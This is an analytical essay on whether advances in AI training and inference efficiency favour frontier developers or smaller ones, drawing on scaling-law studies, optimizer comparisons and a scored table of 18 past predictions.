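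These companies are small only compared with the frontier developers. Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026) cites reports that DeepSeek raised more than $7 billion and Moonshot about $2 billion. DeepSeek's reported funding is less than a tenth of Amazon's capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, but more than a thousand times the cost of V3's final training run. Alibaba, another leading open developer, is one of China's largest companies. DeepSeek's success was therefore never good evidence that a group with only $5.6 million could build a competitive model.

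People with modest hardware benefited more from what these companies released. DeepSeek published R1 along with six smaller models, which it made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters and runs easily on a laptop. But the strongest open models soon became much too large for home use. Mozilla's suggested setup for serving Kimi K3 uses at least 64 accelerators, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. In Mozilla's September 2026 comparison, the best open model that fit on one server scored 10 points below the overall leader, and the best that fit on one GPU was 23 points behind.

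Open models did much better in use than in revenue. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens in August 2026 were open-weight. The available revenue figures are older. From May to September 2025, closed providers received 96% of what customers spent on models there.

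## Whether small experiments reveal who will gain

Investors judged DeepSeek's methods within days, as outsiders. People who develop a technique are better placed to judge it, because they can test how its gain changes with the computing budget before anyone else hears of it. Researchers have run many such tests since 2020, but they often disagree about whether the gain grows or shrinks as the budget increases.

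### Comparing two curves

The developer trains models of several sizes with the old method and fits a curve to their loss, then does the same with the new method. Over a limited range, both curves are usually close to power laws:

Old: L = E + A / Cᵃ

New: L = E + B / Cᵇ

C is the training compute, and E is the loss that no model can remove. Setting the two losses equal shows that the compute-equivalent gain is proportional to C^(b/a − 1), which is constant if the exponents a and b are equal. If b is only 10% larger than a, a developer with a thousand times the compute gets twice the gain, so the test has to measure the exponents very precisely.

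Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's use of this method. Before training Beam, which has 23 billion active parameters, the company tested every proposed change on models with about 300 million to 6 billion. It kept a change only if the gain held up across these sizes, and treated differences of less than 5% as noise. It also gave the small models a smaller pool of training text, so that they repeated text as often as Beam would. Otherwise, changes that help only with fresh text would have looked better than they would be for Beam. Beam's final loss matched the prediction, but Reflection AI found little signal in models with fewer than 500 million active parameters, and most academic experiments use models below that size.

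### The Transformer's growing advantage

Gundlach and colleagues first posted their study in November 2025 and have revised it since. Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team wanted to find out which inventions were responsible. They changed one component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

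| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each sublayer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Marking word order by rotating queries and keys | Adding sine waves | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function in the feed-forward network | GeLU | 1.17 |
| A simpler rescaling formula | Standard layer normalization | 1.09 |

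The choice of schedule for lowering the learning rate made a difference of less than 5%. Four changes separate a 2017-style Transformer from a modern one. Their individual gains multiply to a factor of 3.55, but the four changes together gave a factor of only 1.33.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the leading language models before 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the text. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The second figure probably extrapolates slightly beyond the LSTM data, because the largest LSTM took only about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train and the fitted curve does not reach 4.4 until several times that amount.

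The fitted exponents are 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so the gain grows roughly as C^0.39, and a developer with ten times the budget gets a gain about 2.4 times as large. By the fitted curves, the gap in loss between developers with 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOP would also widen, from 0.48 if both trained LSTMs to 0.54 if both trained Transformers. On either measure, the Transformer helped both developers, but the larger one more.

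The gains from changes since 2017 showed almost no dependence on scale. The old-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093, and switching between AdamW and plain gradient descent barely changed the exponent. But if the difference between 0.089 and 0.093 is real, the gain from the newer components would double between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOP. Experiments this small can show that these gains depend on scale much less than the Transformer's did, but they can't rule out some dependence.

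### From tiny models to the budgets of 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 2023 compute budget. At that budget, they estimate a 352-fold gain from the move from LSTMs to Transformers, a 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla rule, and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

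They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large budgets more than those with small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate perhaps a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would have brought over ten years. They also warn that the most valuable techniques may appear to help only modestly in small experiments, or even to do harm, so people with little compute may fail to recognize them.

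The total is much less certain than the direction. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger and kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, though the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of it. Researchers have put far less effort into tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, so a better LSTM recipe might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, and they assumed that developers followed the Kaplan rule, which developers did only partly.

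The estimated rate of progress also depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models would appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers. Small developers today already use Transformers, so the gap between Transformers and LSTMs is little help in predicting who will gain from the next invention.

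### Sorting techniques into two classes

Sanderson and colleagues proposed a simpler scheme. They call a technique compute-independent if it helps about as much at small budgets as at large ones, and compute-dependent if most of the benefit appears only at large budgets. From published results, they classed the Transformer, mixture of experts, sparse attention and multi-query attention as compute-dependent. They classed layer normalization, rotary position encoding (the rotation method in the table above) and FlashAttention as compute-independent. In sparse attention, each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens. In multi-query attention, all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values.

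They then tested most of these on nanoGPT, a small open-source program for training models like GPT-2. They trained models of two sizes, about 50 and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. A gain below 1 means the technique made training less efficient.

| Technique | Class | Gain, 50 million | Gain, 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
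| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three combined | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two compute-dependent techniques did better in the larger model, as Sanderson and colleagues expected, though by their figures neither became useful. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent techniques fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so on these numbers they favored smaller developers. However, both models trained for the same number of steps, and a fixed training length had also misled the DeepMind team that predicted a maximum useful size for routed models.

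There are other reasons to treat the table cautiously. FlashAttention computes the same result as ordinary attention, so its gain of 1.06 suggests that chance alone can move a result by about 6%. The larger model with sparse attention also reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.42 against 3.54), which should mean a gain above 1 under Sanderson and colleagues' definition. If the loss is correct, sparse attention went from harmful to helpful, and the table understates the support for their classification.

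In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) summarized the work, which he co-authored, and estimated that compute-dependent techniques account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain. He argued that this gives the laboratories with the most compute an advantage in research as well as in training. Tom Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress had not slowed even though few laboratories could afford frontier runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers have.

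### The dispute over mixture of experts

The two studies agree about the Transformer but not about mixture of experts. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a twofold gain at every scale, while Sanderson and colleagues estimate a 7- to 11-fold gain and expect most of it to appear only in very large models. Neither team trained a mixture-of-experts model. Gundlach's team considered routing too difficult to measure at small scale and used earlier papers. Sanderson's team relied on Google's Switch Transformer and on the comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1.

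Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* agrees with Sanderson and colleagues on the direction of the effect, because scaling studies by Krajewski's group and Ant Group both found that the gain grows with compute. That evidence is better than Sanderson's or Gundlach's, since it comes from hundreds of models trained for the purpose. Replacing the constant twofold gain with Ant Group's sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP would raise Gundlach's total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, if the gains multiply. This change would also strengthen the claim that large developers gained more.

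Some techniques help more at small scale. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that removing low-quality text helps when compute is limited, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Such a technique should favor small developers, although they would still have to find or pay for the filtered data.

### Gains that shrink in larger models

Researchers had long suspected that many improvements would not last. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many published changes to the Transformer in one shared program and found that most made no meaningful difference. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Yi Tay and colleagues compared ten designs at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters and found that the best design could change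 with size.

The most thorough recent test involves optimizers, the algorithms that determine how each parameter changes during training. AdamW, the standard choice for years, adjusts each parameter separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon process a whole matrix of weights together, and several research groups reported that they halved the compute needed.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten alternatives to AdamW on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer separately and trained on one to eight times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends. They found that many earlier teams had compared their own optimizers with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe, correcting only the learning rate made AdamW train up to twice as fast.

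Wen and colleagues found that no alternative optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and that the best ones' speedup fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. They also fitted curves that predicted Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, although they trained no models that large. If the trend continued, Muon would help a university training small models but not a frontier developer training large ones.

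Three months later, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found no such trend. The researchers derived rules for changing the learning rate and other settings as a model gets wider and deeper. With these rules, Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly disappeared when they used the wrong rules.

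Qiu and colleagues also explain why such studies can easily disagree. Loss falls slowly as compute increases, with an exponent as low as 0.05. A 2% change in loss can therefore look like a 40% change in compute, as large as the entire advantage they measured for Muon. If a researcher's settings get slightly worse as models grow, a constant gain can appear to shrink to nothing.

Studies from 2026 have not settled the question. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) again found that Muon's gains shrink at larger scales, while the gains of ADANA, a new optimizer, grow. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) measured a 1.55-fold saving for Muon, but only at one level of loss, which is not enough to establish a trend.

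Some of the largest developers adopted Muon before researchers agreed about it. Moonshot AI used a version of it to train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Zhipu AI and DeepSeek also adopted it. Their choices are evidence against a disadvantage at 7 billion parameters and above, but a direct comparison at that size would be stronger evidence.

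Sometimes a technique helps larger models less because of another part of the model. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), starting training with smaller random weights lowered the loss by 0.05 in a model with 100 million parameters but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. The team traced the decline to two features of the model, including the way it rescaled very small numbers. Once they fixed both, the benefit returned. A developer who had stopped after comparing the two sizes would have wrongly concluded that the technique worked better in small models.

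### Gains that small models hide

The opposite mistake is to reject a technique because it shows no benefit in a small model. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested Canon layers, which mix information between neighboring tokens. At 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, models with these layers needed about 30% less training text. At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, a large experiment for a university, most of the benefits did not show. The team had found them earlier by training models on artificial tasks designed to isolate particular skills. They report that these tests cost 100 to 1,000 times less per run and distinguish between designs better than training on ordinary text does. A small developer may therefore be able to identify a useful technique even if it can't measure the gain in real training.

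Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found that adding layers partway through training, which saves compute in the early stages, gives a gain that grows with scale. At 10²⁰ FLOP, a standard Transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute to reach the same loss. To test their forecast, they trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the compute of the largest run used for the fit, and its loss matched the prediction. At that scale, they estimated that a standard Transformer would need 1.8 times as much compute.

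Chen and colleagues project a gain of 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 8,000 times the budget of their check. Even if that is right, large developers gain only modestly more from the technique than small ones. On their figures, a thousandfold larger budget multiplies the gain by about 1.4, whereas it multiplies the Transformer's gain over the LSTM by about 15.

### How much tuning a small test needs

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that models with as few as 4 million parameters can be informative, but only after a very extensive search for good settings. They sampled combinations of settings at random for models with 4 to 34 million parameters. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, they couldn't see a scaling law. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Good settings are easier to find for larger models, since the share of combinations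 that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

This may explain why Reflection AI found so little signal in its smallest models. It also weakens the evidence for the finer distinctions that Gundlach and colleagues draw. They tried eight learning rates per model size and kept most other settings fixed. That may be enough to detect the large difference between LSTMs and Transformers, but it is probably not enough to distinguish an exponent of 0.089 from one of 0.093.

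Lourie and colleagues tested their method on the old question of whether a Transformer should rescale its numbers before or after each sublayer. The original 2017 design did it after. Researchers proposed doing it before in 2018, got mixed results in 2019 and largely settled on it in 2020. Lourie's team reached the same answer with models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. They trained over 1,500 of these models, using less compute in total than it takes to train five models with a billion parameters each.

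Rescaling beforehand was better at every size they explored, but their predictions for larger models depended on what they assumed about the loss that no model can remove. When they let this loss differ between the two designs, the fitted curves crossed, and rescaling afterwards was better at larger sizes. When they assumed it was the same for both, the curves did not cross. Small models are nowhere near that limit, so the experiments can't determine which assumption is right, or whether developers of larger models would gain from rescaling beforehand. Lourie and colleagues trust such curves for about one order of magnitude beyond the data, but the gap between a university's budget and a frontier developer's is much wider.

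### What loss curves leave out

Even a perfect pair of curves shows only how much compute it takes to train a model to a given loss. Sanderson and colleagues put the training gain from multi-query attention at about 1, which means it saves almost no training compute. But in the original 2019 experiments, it cut the time to generate a token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, because the chip had much less stored data to read. The technique mainly benefits people who run models, and a developer could have predicted this only by timing the finished model.

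LoRA and quantization save mostly memory, so there is no curve of training budgets to compare. Before release, a developer can calculate whether a model will fit on one graphics card, but finding out whether the smaller version works well enough takes an experiment.

Loss curves also don't show savings in time. In Sanderson and colleagues' larger model, FlashAttention cut training from 484 minutes to 320, but its measured gain was exactly 1. With Muon, loss curves can overstate the savings. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that Muon kept its advantage per training step in image and video models with up to 15 billion parameters, but that extra calculation and communication between chips canceled some or all of the time saved. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), which used small models and a basic version of the code, AdamW was ahead on language when the two were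 compared by time instead of data. Muon's calculations took up more than half of the training time. A company whose engineers can write faster code may therefore gain from a technique that slows others down.

Curves from small experiments can't show who will adopt a technique or what they will do with the results. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek used the Muon optimizer to train models at a cost far beyond a small developer's budget, then released the weights. People who downloaded those models also benefited from Muon, without running it themselves.

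## How the predictions compare and why some failed

Predictions that a group would gain from an efficiency technique were nearly always right, but predictions that a group would gain ground on its rivals were usually wrong. The table lists 18 predictions about who would benefit or, in one case, lose. It leaves out purely technical forecasts and forecasts for dates still to come, such as Osman's for 2027. "At" means that the prediction appeared when the technique was released.

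| Technique | Who and when | Timing | Predicted beneficiary | Absolute outcome | Relative outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | Hoffmann and colleagues, March 2022 | At | People with smaller hardware | Right | No claim |
| Chinchilla | Online commentator, spring 2022 | After | Providers of GPT-3-like services | Right | No claim |
| Chinchilla | Another commentator, spring 2022 | After | Big companies | Right | No claim |
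| Chinchilla | Nardo, September 2022 | After | Companies with private text | No claim | Wrong |
| Chinchilla | Forecaster, late 2022 | After | 20 to 100 new developers | Right, nearer 20 | No claim |
| Mixture of experts | Switch Transformer team, January 2021 | At | People without a supercomputer | Right | No claim |
| Mixture of experts | Clark and colleagues, early 2022 | After | Smaller developers, by implication | Right | Wrong |
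| FlashAttention | Dao and colleagues, 2022 | At | People with limited computing power | Partly right | No claim |
| FlashAttention-2 | Together AI, July 2023 | At | Developers with large budgets | Unconfirmed | No claim |
| LoRA | Hu and colleagues, June 2021 | At | Providers with many customers | Right | No claim |
| LoRA | Sernau, April 2023 | After | Open-source developers | Right | Wrong so far |
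| QLoRA | QLoRA team, May 2023 | At | Small teams with gaming cards | Right | Right for fine-tuning only |
| Quantization | Dettmers and colleagues, August 2022 | At | Researchers with the least resources | Right | No claim |
| Quantization | Dettmers and colleagues, August 2022 | At | Organizations with many GPUs | Right | Too vague |
| DeepSeek's methods | Investors, January 2025 | After | NVIDIA, as the loser | Wrong | No claim |
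| DeepSeek's methods | LeCun, January 2025 | After | Open-weight developers | No claim | Wrong |
| DeepSeek's methods | Amodei, January 2025 | After | Frontier developers | Right | Half right |
| DeepSeek's methods | Nadella, January 2025 | After | Cloud providers | Right | No claim |

Of the 16 predictions about absolute gain or loss, 13 were right and only the investors' was clearly wrong. Six predictions about relative position are specific enough to score. The QLoRA team's was right on a narrow measure, Amodei's was half right, and the other four were wrong.

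The table contains no predictions made before release. All five clear misses came afterwards, when the predictors had more evidence, probably because people writing later made bolder claims. Researchers announcing a method mostly wrote that it would help someone, while later commentators wrote about who would win.

### Five explanations for the errors

The next table compares five possible explanations with the seven predictions that were wrong or only partly right.

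| Prediction | Absolute gain mistaken for relative | Fixed quantity moved | Judged by first version | Providers overlooked | Missing complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nardo | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Clark and colleagues | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Dao and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Sernau | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Investors | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| LeCun | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
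| Amodei, on rivals dropping out | No | Partly | No | No | No |

Sernau is the clearest case of mistaking an absolute gain for a relative one. In his memo, which Patel and Ahmad published, he cited Koala, a Berkeley chatbot that cost $100 to train. In over half of comparisons, users preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference. This was good evidence that people with little money could now do much more, but OpenAI could also fine-tune its models, and it had better ones to start from. LeCun may have made a similar mistake, although he compared open models directly with closed ones. Nardo and Clark's team considered relative advantages from the start, so this explanation doesn't fit them.

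Three predictions treated as fixed something that later changed. Nardo assumed a fixed supply of text, and investors apparently assumed that people would not use much more AI if it got cheaper. Clark and colleagues kept the amount of training text fixed. They thought their analysis would hold for other amounts even if their exact numbers did not, but the analysis did not hold.

This explanation is easy to overuse, because every forecast, even a correct one, holds something fixed, and after a failure we can always find a quantity that changed. It is most convincing for Nardo and Clark's team because they wrote down the number they were assuming. For Amodei, we have to guess that he expected his rivals' budgets to stay small.

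Clark's team also studied early routers, and suggested that future researchers look for one whose benefit does not shrink as models grow. Better designs probably did not cause the reversal, though. Tian and colleagues found that the advantage over dense models grew with the compute budget, but the effect of changing the experts' size did not depend on it. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), from the same Ling project, also reports an advantage that grows with compute, averaging about threefold. LeCun's error is a clearer case of judging a technique by its first version. He made his claim days after R1's release, when the gap between open and closed models was unusually small.

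The Switch Transformer team, Hoffmann's team and the QLoRA team correctly predicted that users would gain, but their predictions were incomplete because they did not mention providers, who also gained. Overlooking providers may also have contributed to the investors' mistake, since cloud companies bought many of the chips that investors thought NVIDIA would not sell.

A missing complement is something else that people need before they can benefit from a technique, such as a good base model for someone using LoRA. Sernau knew that the work he admired depended on Meta's leaked weights. But his timeline lists models that the chip company Cerebras had trained from scratch in March 2023, and there he concludes that the community no longer depended on LLaMA. In practice, open developers kept depending on companies that could afford to train large models. Dao's team hoped that faster attention would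 let people with few resources train large models, but those people still had to pay for the rest of the training.

The same factor helps explain why other predictions came true. Dettmers and colleagues tied theirs to the public release of large models, and companies did release them. Nardo made the opposite mistake, predicting a shortage of text that did not happen.

### A simple rule

The predictors would have done at least as well by assuming that every technique benefits everyone and leaves the largest actors in the lead. Pilz and colleagues expect roughly this outcome when all actors have equal access to improvements.

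The rule correctly predicts all 14 of the clearly scored absolute outcomes, if "everyone" includes NVIDIA, while the predictors got 13 right. It also correctly predicts the relative outcomes that Clark's team, Sernau and LeCun got wrong. It does worse than the QLoRA team, because small teams did catch up in their ability to fine-tune medium-sized models. The rule doesn't apply to Nardo's prediction, which compared some large companies with others.

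Leaving aside Amodei's half-right prediction, the rule beats the predictors four times and loses once. If the rule and the predictors were equally likely to win each time, a split at least this uneven would occur 37.5% of the time. This is weak evidence for the rule, especially since anyone proposing it now already knows the outcomes. The DeepSeek predictions are a fairer test because Pilz and colleagues published their argument in November 2023, over a year earlier. The rule did well on those, but they all concern a single event.

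Some techniques also failed to help certain groups or left them worse off, so the prediction that everyone gains is not quite true. FlashAttention-3 did not benefit A100 owners. A mixture of experts trained on a large budget can be a worse choice than a dense model for someone with a single gaming card. Training small models on enormous amounts of text made it harder for universities to train competitive ones.

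The second half of the rule is too limited, because a lead can grow or shrink a lot without passing to someone else. It also doesn't identify which large company will be ahead. Meta was the leading open developer in 2023, but Chinese companies had replaced it by 2026.

Pilz and colleagues describe two situations in which the size of a developer's lead in performance may not match the size of its lead in the market. In the first, performance reaches a practical ceiling. If an application only has to recognize a fixed set of voice commands, improving the speech model adds nothing once it recognizes them all, so smaller companies can catch up. Even then, the leader may keep its customers if it has built its model into products they already use. In the second, companies compete directly, and a tiny advantage can bring a large reward. For example, a trading firm slightly faster than its rivals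 can take most of the profit from a brief price difference. The rule predicts the same outcome in both situations, although a small developer might do well in one and very badly in the other.

### Huang on methods built for hyperscale providers

Huang (2026) argues in *Democratizing LLM Efficiency* that the most celebrated efficiency methods help hyperscale providers, which run huge data centers, but become overhead for nearly everyone else. The paper's examples are mixture of experts, speculative decoding (in which a small model drafts text for a large one to check), and complex systems that search a collection of documents before answering.

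He compares this to computer scientists' habit of judging algorithms by how they behave on infinitely large inputs. Fixed overhead doesn't matter at that scale, but a hospital has a limited number of patients, so it may matter most there. He proposes counting the staff time a method needs, perhaps in engineer-weeks, as well as its computation.

Of the techniques in the table, mixture of experts fits Huang's argument best, though only for some actors. A hospital or a mid-sized company with a few dozen simultaneous users could easily end up reading most of the model from memory while giving each expert little work. A single person running their own copy is better off. An idle expert takes up memory but uses no computation, contrary to Huang's claim that idle experts waste both computation and capacity.

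The other techniques mostly count against a general version of his claim, and he doesn't apply it to all of them. He says FlashAttention and similar designs are often easy to adopt, because developers have already built them into open models, but extremely difficult for anyone who has to train from scratch. He thinks LoRA requires modest expertise and carefully chosen data. His list of promising research directions leaves out quantization, which many people use just by downloading a smaller file.

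Huang's argument is strongest as a warning about organizations that fall between a lone user and a cloud provider, a group that none of the 18 predictions named. He cites other researchers' measurements but reports none of his own, and he recommends two simpler methods that he helped develop.

### Epoch AI on copying

Companies with little compute can also try to keep up by copying. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether copying could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The answer depends on whether copying helps companies with less compute more than it helps those with more.

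Epoch AI doubts that it does for ideas. Within seven months, academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. They had only limited public information and used about half the computation, but their version scored 80 on a standard test, compared with AlphaFold's 90. Rich companies can copy poorer ones just as easily, especially when the poorer ones publish their models. Even a company that learned everything about a rival's model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own.

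Copying a model's abilities works better. A developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, a method loosely called distillation. This takes surprisingly little text. DeepSeek trained smaller versions of R1 on only about 4 billion tokens of R1's output, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

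The lag of open-weight models provides a rough check on this. In the meek-models paper, Gundlach and colleagues assume that frontier training compute grows 5-fold a year and that better algorithms multiply its effect by 2.8 a year, so effective compute grows 14-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods would be about 10 months behind.

| Comparison | Lag of open models | Implied gap in effective compute |
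|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capabilities index, 2026 | 4 months | 2.4-fold |
| Cybersecurity, 2026 | 6–7 months | 4- to 5-fold |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | 6- to 9-fold |

The cybersecurity figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the private-benchmark figure comes from *How far behind are open models?*. Open developers seem to have closed much of a tenfold gap on the general index, as Epoch AI guessed, but they have closed hardly any of it on private benchmarks. This fits Epoch AI's warning that distilled models may do better on well-known benchmarks than in general. The calculation is crude, because some open developers have far more than a tenth of the frontier's compute and the growth rates come from earlier years.

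Epoch AI's position also agrees with the table. Open developers neither overtook the leaders, which Sernau and LeCun had expected, nor dropped out, which Amodei had expected. Distillation may partly explain why Amodei was wrong about that. But Epoch AI already knew most of this when it wrote in April 2026, so agreement with these cases is only weak support for its position.

### The meek-models argument

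The MIT group behind the meek-models papers expects cheap models to converge on the best ones in the long run. In the first paper, Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one who starts at $1,000 and raises spending about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The difference in their losses after t years is

ΔL = R × [(g_a g_h)^(−αt) − (g_a g_h g_i)^(−αt)]

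R is the loss at the start that training could still remove. The yearly growth factors are 2.8 for algorithms (g_a), 1.4 for hardware (g_h) and 3.57 for spending (g_i), and α is 0.155. With these values, the gap peaks at 24% of R after about 3.3 years, then falls to 10% after ten years and 1.4% after twenty.

The group's own data from 2025 were mixed. Models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens quickly caught up with the best models. When the researchers instead used model size as a rough guide to training budget, the gap seemed constant or growing. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a brief on this research, suggests that the biggest advantages of huge training budgets may already be in the past. The lag of open models shows little sign of this, averaging three months in an earlier comparison by Epoch AI and four in 2026.

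This does not refute the argument, partly because the developers of open models have also been raising their budgets. In the follow-up paper, Fogelson and colleagues add that capability indexes of this kind rise roughly with the logarithm of compute. These indexes have no upper limit, so Fogelson and colleagues would not expect the gap on them to close.

They give the example of two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible. The success rate can't exceed 100%, so this engineer will eventually notice little difference between cheap and expensive models. The other wants to hand over the longest task a model can finish reliably, and may always prefer expensive models. Halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute.

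The convergence argument works best for abilities that people need only at a certain level, because open models can reach that level while still trailing closed ones. Open-weight models lag in cybersecurity, but Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that one of them, GLM 5.3, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 each. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, similarly write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

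None of the 18 predictions can settle whether the argument is right, because the argument has no deadline and allows the gap to grow first. It also depends on everyone having access to better algorithms. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy could slow the catch-up considerably, but they expect it to continue as long as some progress is shared.

### How little 18 predictions can prove

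An exact binomial interval, calculated here by the Clopper–Pearson method, gives the range of true hit rates that are compatible with a small sample. For 13 hits in 14 predictions of absolute gain or loss, the lower limit of the 95% interval is the p that solves

14p¹³(1 − p) + p¹⁴ = 0.025

The left side of the equation is the chance of getting at least 13 right. Solving it gives a lower limit of 66%, and a similar calculation gives an upper limit of 99.8%. For predictions about relative position, one clear hit in six gives an interval from 0.4% to 64%, so predictions like these could be right almost never or more than half the time.

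Even these intervals are too narrow, because the predictions are not independent. Five of the 18 are about Chinchilla and four are about the same week in January 2025. If each of the six techniques or groups of techniques counts as one case, four of the six had no wrong, partial or unconfirmed absolute predictions, and the interval is 22% to 96%. Measuring a hit rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points would take about 100 independent predictions.

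Adding more cases chosen in the same way would not help, because all the techniques in the table are famous for having worked. If 100 papers each promised to help small laboratories, but only 20 of the methods worked outside the original experiments, anyone who looked back at only those 20 because they had become famous would find a success rate of 100% instead of 20%. The table leaves out predictions about who would gain from the many Transformer changes that made no difference in Narang and colleagues' tests, and most of those predictions would have been wrong.

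Fame also affects which predictions people remember. SiliconANGLE's *Google and OpenAI struggling to keep up with open-source AI* (2023) reports that Sernau's memo spread quickly among Google staff before it leaked. A memo arguing that Google would probably stay ahead might never have leaked. The table may therefore contain too many bold claims about relative position, which would make people seem worse at predicting it than they are.

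Hindsight makes the scores less reliable too. Clark's team never named smaller developers as the winners, so that entry depends on how someone who already knows the prediction failed interprets their formula. The QLoRA team's prediction, the only relative success, counts as a hit only if small teams are judged by their ability to fine-tune models. If they were judged by the overall quality of their models, the prediction would be wrong, leaving no hits in six and an interval from 0% to 46%. Counting both that prediction and Amodei's as hits would give an interval from 4% to 78%. Hindsight also weakens the explanations for the errors, since five explanations chosen after the fact can easily be made to fit seven errors.
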